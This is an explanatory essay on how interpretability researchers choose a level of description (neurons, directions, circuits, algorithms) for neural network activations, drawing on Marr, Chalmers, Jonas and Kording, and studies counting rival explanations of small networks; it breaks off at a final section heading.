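# Choosing a Level of Description for Interpreting Neural Network Activations

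## What are activations, and at what levels can they be described?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they are set during training and stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers it produces along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The network computes them in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes on the new numbers. A layer's activations for one input form a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order.

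Anyone who can run the program can save every one of these numbers exactly, but the record is hard to read. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows two encodings of one sentence side by side. One is a syntax tree, which shows the words and how they group. The other is a network's vector, which starts 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763 and continues for dozens of entries. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do through their internal workings, has to start from vectors like this one.

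### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then reads from the vector at each token position and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

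A transformer block has two parts, an attention layer and then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of block $\ell$ on the stream $h$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Applied block after block, it makes the stream at any depth equal to the starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far.

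Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position available to it, then adds in a weighted average of their contents. A head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while a large model's stream can have tens of thousands.

The MLP layer handles each position separately. It computes

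$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream vector to a wider hidden layer, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the stream's width. The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed offsets. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a transformer, a neuron is one of these hidden units, taken after $\sigma$ has acted.

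An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the layers above contain about as many again. Because all these neurons have to pass information through the same stream, Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret.

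### One state, two lists of units

If a layer has two neurons and their activations for some input are 3 and 4, the layer's state is the point (3, 4) on a plane.

One can also describe the same point using directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the state has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it has the value −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. The layer's state is therefore (3, 4) in terms of neurons and (5, 0) in terms of these two directions. Either pair of numbers determines the other, so both describe the same state, but two units are active in the first description and only one in the second.

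A set of axes like this is called a basis. Changing the basis also need not change what the rest of the network computes, provided that its weights change to match. For example, if a unit in the next layer computes twice the first neuron's activation plus the second's, it gets 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. In the new basis, its weights are 2 and −1, so it still gets 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10.

The choice still matters to people who have to read the numbers. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. McCoy and colleagues give an example closer to neural networks. If the letters A, B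 and C are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the pair CA becomes the vector [3, 1], which is easy to read. If the space is then stretched, rotated and shifted, people can no longer read the numbers, although the pairs keep a consistent geometric arrangement. A network can undo such a transformation with ordinary weights, so it may still be able to use numbers that look like noise to a person.

### Why some coordinates are privileged

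Every basis has been equally good so far, but the choice matters once a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. If the two hidden units hold 3 and −4 before ReLU, ReLU gives (3, 0). Along the two slanted directions, the same starting point has the values −1.4 and −4.8. Applying ReLU to those values makes both zero, which puts the layer at the origin instead of at (3, 0). Because the result depends on the basis, a network that applies the function to the neurons singles out the neuron axes.

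Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that the activation function "breaks the symmetry", and generally reserves the word "neuron" for such coordinates. A privileged basis makes a network's features (the properties it encodes) more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. One proposed reason why features often fail to line up is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

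No function acts on the residual stream's coordinates separately. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and rotating the matrices to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. By this reasoning, coordinate 17 of the stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found that between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. In a stream without preferred axes, large features would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. Yet randomly rotating a version of the model whose normalisation step treats all axes alike barely changed its prediction error, and models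 trained with random rotations built in did as well as the original. The special coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training that the network does not need, which suggests that a coordinate can stand out statistically without being a natural unit of the computation. The researchers tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, a standard training procedure that rescales the update to each weight separately.

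### From neurons to sentences

A level of description is a choice of which units and which differences between states to mention and which to ignore. Interpretability researchers have worked at several levels, listed here roughly from low to high.

| Level | What the description mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | The activation of one hidden unit | A neuron in an image model that responds to curves |
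| Direction | One weighted combination of neurons | A male–female direction among word vectors |
| Subspace | Several directions taken together | A circle on which a model arranges items that recur in a cycle |
| Circuit | Some components and the connections between them | Two attention heads that together continue a repeated phrase |
| Algorithm | A series of steps, whatever carries them out | Find the subject, find its number, choose the matching verb form |
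| Sentence | Something the system takes to be true | "There is a black tile on e4" |

The male–female direction is the difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The direction need not correspond to any single coordinate. Directions are much harder to search than neurons. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that one can go through a layer's neurons one at a time, and in principle through all $2^n$ groups of $n$ neurons. Directions that don't line up with individual neurons form a continuum, and finding the interesting ones requires an extra tool trained on top of the network, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active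 units).

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. In the standard example, the induction circuit, one attention head records the preceding token at each position. A second head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Barack Obama" has appeared once, the next "Barack" makes "Obama" more likely. The nodes can be neurons, directions or whole heads, so someone studying circuits still has to choose a unit.

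The descriptions at the top of the table are whole sentences. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that a list of the concepts active in a system captures less than a sentence does. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence doesn't show whether the system holds it as a belief, a goal or a supposition.

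To represent a sentence, a network needs more structure than a sum of the vectors for individual concepts. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3], "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and a network encodes "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Sums ignore order, so a network that only added vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. It therefore needs some way to mark which word fills which role. McCoy and colleagues propose multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding the results.

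*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lists two levels that are not in the table, the geometry of activity across many units and, for computations that extend over time, the path the activity follows. Researchers also use terms inconsistently. "Feature" has meant a neuron, a direction, a unit of a sparse autoencoder and a node in a circuit, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this inconsistency to a real disagreement about which level is right.

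### What, how, and in what hardware

An older sense of "level" in the study of the mind also comes from Marr, who illustrated it with a supermarket cash register. The first level, the computational, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as adding decimal digits from right to left with carrying. The third covers the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, on very different hardware.

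The number of levels need not be three. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper by Marr from 1976, lists four, with a separate level for how an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

Neurons, subspaces and circuits differ in grain, meaning the size and shape of the piece being described. Marr's levels differ in the kind of question an explanation answers, and all three can apply to the same piece of machinery. Studying the transistors at any scale won't explain why a shop needs addition. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the levels with grammar in a language model. At the computational level, the claim is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that it first locates the subject, then identifies its number, then picks the verb form. At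 the implementation level, the claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

A computational explanation does not require examining activations. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. The researchers attribute the difference to training, which rewarded the model for predicting likely text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29.

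Because there are two kinds of level, the same research can be classified differently. Ku and colleagues put neurons, circuits, sparse autoencoders and the geometry of activations at Marr's implementation level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats recent work on the insides of trained models as the study of representations and algorithms, Marr's middle level. Both classifications make sense, because one finding can include a fact about the machinery (a certain direction in a certain layer becomes active) and a claim about representation (that direction stands for a plural subject). Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

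### Probes, interventions and ablation

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, information about that property can be extracted from the activations, but the network may not use it.

An intervention sets an internal value by hand to see what changes downstream. Mueller and colleagues express the size of the change as an indirect effect,

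$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

which is some measure $m$ of the output for input $x$ when the internal value $z$ is left alone at $z_1$, minus the same measure when the experimenter forces $z$ to $z_2$.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a value, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. The result depends on the units used to describe the layer. If a layer's activations are (3, 4), zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 4), while zeroing the component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0).

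The unit in the next layer computed 10 from this state. Ablating the first neuron lowers the unit's output to 4, and ablating the second lowers it to 6. Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) lowers it to 0, while ablating the perpendicular direction leaves it at 10.

Probes and interventions work best together. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to recover facts from a language model's activations, such as how much of a certain colour the first beaker has. In a later experiment, which Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and trained probes to read the state of the board from its activations, including whether square e4 held a black tile. They then changed the activations so that the probe's output went from black to white, and the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence than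 the probe alone, because the altered state had the effects that a belief about a white tile ought to have.

The Othello researchers, though, already knew that the board had squares, that each square was black, white or empty, and that these were the facts to look for. Two questions arise for someone who has only the activations and lacks that knowledge. Can they work out what a system represents from a low-level record of its activity, without any report from the system? And does that question have an answer before someone has chosen a level of description?

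## Does a complete record of activity fix what a system represents?

This question could be about determination or readability. Determination means that the low-level facts about a system settle what it represents, so two systems alike in every low-level respect would represent the same things. Readability means that someone who had only those facts could work out what the system represents. Determination can hold without readability, just as a large number has only one set of prime factors even though nobody may be able to find them. If determination fails, no method can work out what the system represents from those facts alone, because they support several answers equally well.

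A record of activity also contains only part of the low-level facts. It lists the states a system went through. What the system would have done in other circumstances depends on its wiring or weights, which the record leaves out.

### A chip with every transistor on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether a complete record of activity is readable. They applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulator to run old video games. The simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall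 for ten seconds each, and treated the games as they would three behaviours of an animal.

The chip makes a good test because engineers already know how it works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and then an arithmetic unit may act on numbers held in registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards a description like this.

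In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled a single transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. By the usual logic of such studies, the 186 would include "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding bits, and the pattern would probably not hold for other games.

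The other methods also found structure in the data.

| Method | Finding | Why it explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves, which relate a transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
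| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the group | Brains show the same pattern, although the chip's interactions are very simple |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
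| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read–write signal | Knowing that these signals exist says little about how the chip processes information |

Many of these findings are true, but none leads to a description of the chip in terms of instructions, registers and adders, the level at which engineers understand it.

Jonas and Kording list several differences between brains and chips that might make the comparison unfair. Neurons are analogue, work slowly and in parallel, have far more inputs than transistors, and are products of evolution. The researchers also had to convert the transistors' on–off states into something like nerve impulses before they could use some of the methods. They argue, however, that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic, it has one kind of part, and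 experimenters can manipulate all of it. They see little reason to think that the same methods would give more meaningful results when applied to a brain.

The experiment itself also had limits. The chip only started up the games, and nobody played them, so much of what it can do never appeared in the data. Each game also used many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They add that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

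The study is therefore evidence that researchers cannot work out what the chip represents from a complete record of its activity if they use a certain set of methods and have no strong hypothesis about what to look for. It is not evidence that the record fails to fix what the chip represents, since a simulator built from the chip's wiring runs the games correctly. Researchers can record and change everything inside an artificial neural network, as they can with the chip. But nobody designed the network's inner parts, so there is no engineer's description to check an answer against.

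### Could a rock run any program?

Jonas and Kording could assume that their chip has a correct description, but some philosophers have denied that physical facts determine even which program a system is running. Hilary Putnam gives the best-developed argument for this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before replying to it.

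A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules about which state follows which. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let $s_1$ be the collection of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. Now define two new states:

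$$a = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6.$$

During those seven minutes the rock goes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and any system that never repeats a state. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton.

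In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle (1990) argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program. His deeper objection was that being a 0 or a 1, unlike having a certain mass, is not a physical property. In his view, a physical state counts as a symbol only if someone treats it as one.

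Both arguments are about computation, but they also raise a problem for representation. If any mapping from physical states to a program's states is acceptable, a network's states could represent anything an interpreter chose.

Chalmers replies that the rock has only gone through one sequence of states, once, while an automaton's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. To implement the automaton, a system must go from state a to state b however it reached state a, and it must have the right transitions even for states that never occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock seems to flip a bit repeatedly. But a rock at temperature T in the evening may not warm to T+1, so being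 in state 0 does not make the rock go to state 1.

Requiring a system to satisfy an automaton's "what would happen if" conditions excludes little on its own. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for the automaton's run from one starting state. Other dial settings can cover the states that this run never reaches. The system then satisfies all of these conditions, and Chalmers accepts that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

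Inputs make the trick harder, because the system must then respond differently to different inputs, but a record of all past inputs is enough to make it work again. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. If the first machine has a dial and an input memory, it counts as implementing the second.

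Chalmers's remedy is to require internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value depends on the current values of the components. A fake implementation now has to store the whole previous state in every component. With three components, the implementation triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is $3^{100}$ (about $5 \times 10^{47}$) times its original size. No realistic system can grow this much, so only a small fraction of physical systems implement any given complex automaton of this kind.

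Chalmers leaves some problems open. His definition still admits the exploding systems as a logical possibility. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers with virtual memory can move a value from place to place. It fits neural networks badly as well, because directions in activation space can share neurons. Yet dropping the demand altogether would bring the triviality back. (A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps, which translate a network's states into an algorithm's variables, raises a similar problem for neural networks.)

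The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another restriction, Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 robust mapping account. It requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The warming rock fails this test because its temperature shows how far along the sequence it is, while a computational state of 0 does not.

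Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every system implements every computation, but he thinks the deeper problem would remain because symbols would still depend on an observer. Chalmers answers that whether a system implements a given automaton is objective. But he accepts that most systems implement several automata at once, and that which description people use may depend on their purposes. So even if Chalmers is right, the physical facts determine which computational descriptions are true but do not single one out.

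In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. A trace is the sequence of states the automaton goes through, and Chalmers had already objected that this is much less than an automaton. A file of recorded activations is also a trace. If Chalmers is right, researchers cannot tell from even a perfect file alone which computation a network performs. They also need the weights, or the ability to intervene and see what would have happened, and with artificial networks they usually have both.

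### One tiny network and 45,000 readings

Even complete knowledge of a network may not be enough to fix what it represents. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a fully known network pass the field's own tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to go through every possible circuit. Explanations had to take the form of logic gates, so the researchers had chosen a kind of description in advance.

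They ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then searched for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, consistent with its activations and the labels of the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they copied a neuron's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The network's output had to match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They found 159 minimal mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

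In another of the paper's XOR networks, one neuron can be read as either of two logic gates. Its activation is high when both inputs are off, middling when one is on, and low when both are on. If an analyst counts activations above −0.003 as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron computes "not both". With the cutoff at 0.321, it computes "neither". Both cutoffs separate the activations cleanly, and the analyst can label the rest of the circuit to fit either one. Each cutoff ignores a different distinction between the neuron's states, so an analyst who has decided to describe the network in logic gates must still choose which distinction to ignore.

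Some of the algorithms that fit this network differ only superficially. Two of them are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". The same neurons can carry out the intermediate steps of each, with 0 and 1 swapped, and few people would call these rival explanations. Other differences are more substantial. For example, either of two neurons can serve as the one that computes "at least one", and some of the algorithms have an extra step.

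Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had just one circuit reading.

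Training a network on several logic gates at once instead reduced the number of explanations. The number fell significantly as the tasks rose to four, then did not change significantly. The researchers had expected extra tasks to make a network use its activations more efficiently, leaving fewer spare parts for alternative explanations. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. In a somewhat larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

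Méloux and colleagues point out that people who want to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. For people who want to know how the network actually works, the current tests are too weak to single out one explanation. Choosing the simplest circuit did not solve this in these experiments, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify leaving any part out. They also suggest checking explanations against several criteria at once. If a system can report on its own states, its reports might be another way to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations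 posit different entities but make the same predictions.

These results are strong evidence against readability by current tests, at least for small networks. Their bearing on determination is less clear, because a stricter test might reveal that one explanation was correct all along, or there may be no single correct explanation in terms of logic gates.

### Can relations fix content from the inside?

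Lässig (2025), however, proposes in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* that the relations among a system's own states can fix what each of them represents, without an outside interpreter. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it, but Lässig argues that the brain state of someone who sees a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig makes the argument conditional on narrow representationalism, the view that the brain's internal state alone determines what an experience represents, and acknowledges that this view is controversial.

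Lässig measures ambiguity as the uncertainty about the interpretation $I$ that remains once someone knows the representation $R$:

$$H(I \mid R) = -\sum_r p(r) \sum_i p(i \mid r)\,\log_2 p(i \mid r).$$

If ten interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If only one is possible, it is zero.

The experiment used networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with one output neuron per digit. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to identify each one from their relations alone, namely the similarities between their incoming weights, which form a ten-by-ten table. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks with known labels to make a reference, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of each new network's output neurons to find the one whose table best matched the reference.

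This method identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. In networks with standard training, it identified 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so one cannot tell from a network's performance how ambiguous its representations are by this measure.

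Accuracy also depended on the number of relations. With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions and so cannot be used to tell them apart. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons, up to all ten. In a separate test on the input neurons, a trained decoder estimated how far each neuron's pixel lay from the centre of the image. It explained up to 84 per cent of the variance, and this time did better on networks with standard training than on those with dropout.

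An obvious objection is that the matching procedure is itself an outside interpreter. Lässig replies that it discovers structure instead of imposing it, and that a reference made from networks with one architecture also works on networks with other architectures. This answers the worry about arbitrary mappings well, since most ways of assigning digits to the neurons fit the reference badly. But the method still depends on outside information. Without the five labelled networks, the similarities would show a neuron's place among the ten but would not connect that place with the digit seven.

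Lässig accepts a version of this point. The experiment measures $H(I \mid R, C)$, the ambiguity that remains when the decoder also has some context $C$, such as the kind of network and the property to decode. Lässig hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context as well. In one test, a classifier used the relations to tell whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing. It was 99.8 per cent accurate, though it too had learned from labelled examples. The context also includes a choice of level, because Lässig had decided to treat single output neurons as the units and the ten digits as the possible contents before measuring any ambiguity.

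## Must the level of description be chosen first?

Like Lässig, Méloux and colleagues chose a kind of description before they began, and some writers think that nobody can avoid doing so. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any claim about what a system represents picks out some units of the system and some differences between their states that matter.
2. The raw record of the system's activity does not single out those units or those differences.
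3. Therefore, a claim about what the system represents is neither true nor false until someone specifies a level of description.

Several writers defend parts of this argument, though they do not all mean the same thing by a level.

### Feathers, ants and traffic lights

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. His example from vision is the retinal ganglion cell, which carries signals from the eye towards the brain. Tracing the cell's wiring can explain how it responds to light. But explaining why the patch of the image it responds to is circular, with regions that excite or inhibit the cell, also requires some of the mathematics of filtering images. Marr therefore urged extreme caution in inferring representations from recordings of neurons, especially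 before researchers know what information the system has to represent.

This is a good reason to doubt that recordings alone reveal the right units. It does not quite support choosing a unit, though, because Marr's levels are kinds of question. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* interprets his top level as determining which phenomenon needs a mechanism. Someone who knows that a network must track whether a subject is plural knows what to look for, but still has to find out whether neurons, directions or something else carry the information.

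The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more concerned with units. In a dialogue in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), an anteater talks with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary by drawing trails in damp ground with a stick and reading the trails the ants form in reply. No single ant understands the conversation. The ants form teams, which combine into larger teams, and the anteater reads the highest-level teams, which Hofstadter calls symbols. The same ants once made up a colony with a different character, until a flood scattered them and they regrouped as Aunt Hillary, so a list of the ants would not distinguish the two colonies. Hofstadter compares looking for meaning in single ants to trying to assign an idea to each letter of the alphabet so that *The Pickwick Papers* makes sense letter by letter.

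Later in the book, Hofstadter asks what it would take to read someone's beliefs from a description of their brain. He thinks the description would have to be "chunked", meaning that it groups the activity of many neurons into symbols and leaves out the detail. It would also have to catalogue the beliefs that various likely circumstances would probably bring out, rather than simply list beliefs, because people can produce endless beliefs that they have never considered. Like Chalmers's reply to Putnam, this makes the answer depend on what the system would do in other situations. However, Hofstadter's colony is imaginary, and he gives no procedure for finding the symbols in a real brain.

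In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. For a traffic light in Rome, one observable might be colour, with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it needs a fourth value, because the lights there show red and amber together for part of the cycle. Someone building a traffic light would use wavelength instead. Floridi argues that the level determines which questions make sense and have answers in principle. If colour is the only observable, the question of how bright the light is has no answer.

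A poor choice of level can also make an orderly system look random. Floridi imagines watching a chess game but seeing only which pieces stand on each file, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook that moves along its file seems to stay still, and whether a move captures a piece seems random. Someone who also had a record of the rows could combine the two and recover the whole game.

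### Do the premises hold?

The claim "this network represents the subject as plural" mentions no neuron or direction, so it may look like a counterexample to the premise that every such claim picks out units. But here the unit is the whole network. The claim still sorts the network's possible states $S$ into two groups, as a function

$$c: S \to \{0, 1\}$$

would, with 1 for the states in which the network represents a plural subject and 0 for the rest. A huge number of states get the value 1, and the claim ignores all the differences among them.

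A more serious difficulty is that one claim can cover many levels. "Some direction in layer 12 stands for a plural subject" is true or false even if nobody has said which direction. A broader claim is that the network represents plural subjects at some level. If anything can count as a level, that will almost always be true, for much the same reason that a rock runs every program in Putnam's argument. A useful claim therefore has to limit the levels it covers, though it can leave open which of them applies.

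A file of activations already has units, since it lists one number per neuron, but these need not be the units that carry information, even in a privileged basis. The file also doesn't show which differences matter. In one of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, a neuron computed "not both" or "neither" depending on where the analyst put the cutoff. The philosopher James McAllister raises the general problem that data contain many patterns while the world presumably contains far fewer phenomena, so researchers need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

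The weights can rule out some levels of description. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the only unit reading from them computes twice the first activation plus the second. The states (3, 4) and (4, 2) both give 10, so nothing later in the network can depend on the difference between them, whatever level the analyst chooses. The case for choosing a level first is therefore much stronger when the analyst has only a record of activations than when they have the complete low-level facts. Even these facts may leave many levels open. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that the map was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

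Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't make representation a matter of opinion. Claims about speed also depend on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. "She is moving at 5 kilometres an hour" is incomplete until someone specifies the frame, but whether it is then true is a matter of fact. If levels of description work the same way, choosing one completes a claim about representation, but the claim can still be false.

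### What "first" can mean

Saying that the level must be chosen first could mean that a claim can't be true or false without one, regardless of when someone specifies it. It could also mean that researchers must choose a level before they gather data, or that they must choose one level for every purpose and never change it.

The argument supports only logical priority, because neither premise is about the order in which researchers work. A claim can also be complete at one level today and at another tomorrow. Floridi likewise says that a theory commits to a level before it commits to a model, but that this order is "purely logical".

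The Othello network shows that the level of description doesn't always have to be chosen first. The original researchers expected the network to represent which squares were black and which were white. As Mueller and colleagues recount, later work found that it distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's, so its representation switches with every turn. The later researchers could redescribe the network because all its activations were still available. The timing of the choice matters more with brains, because someone who puts an electrode next to one neuron has already chosen a unit and can't go back later to record the neurons it missed. Even with artificial networks, researchers have to choose which inputs to run and which interventions to try.

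Some interpretability researchers do seem to mean that the level must be chosen before analysis begins. McCoy and colleagues write that researchers must decide which aspect of a network to analyse before analysing it, and that if they are wrong about the basic units, their analyses "will be doomed". For example, studying single neurons will reveal little if the network stores information in subspaces that don't line up with neurons.

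This warning is hard to reconcile with the argument's conclusion. A choice of level can be wrong only if there is a fact about which level is right, so McCoy and colleagues must think that a network has units of its own, such as their products of word and role vectors, which researchers can find or miss. On their view, choosing the wrong level is more like looking in the wrong place than forgetting to say "relative to the track". "Doomed" also seems too strong, because the Othello researchers could already change the network's moves using a description that others later improved.

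### How researchers choose in practice

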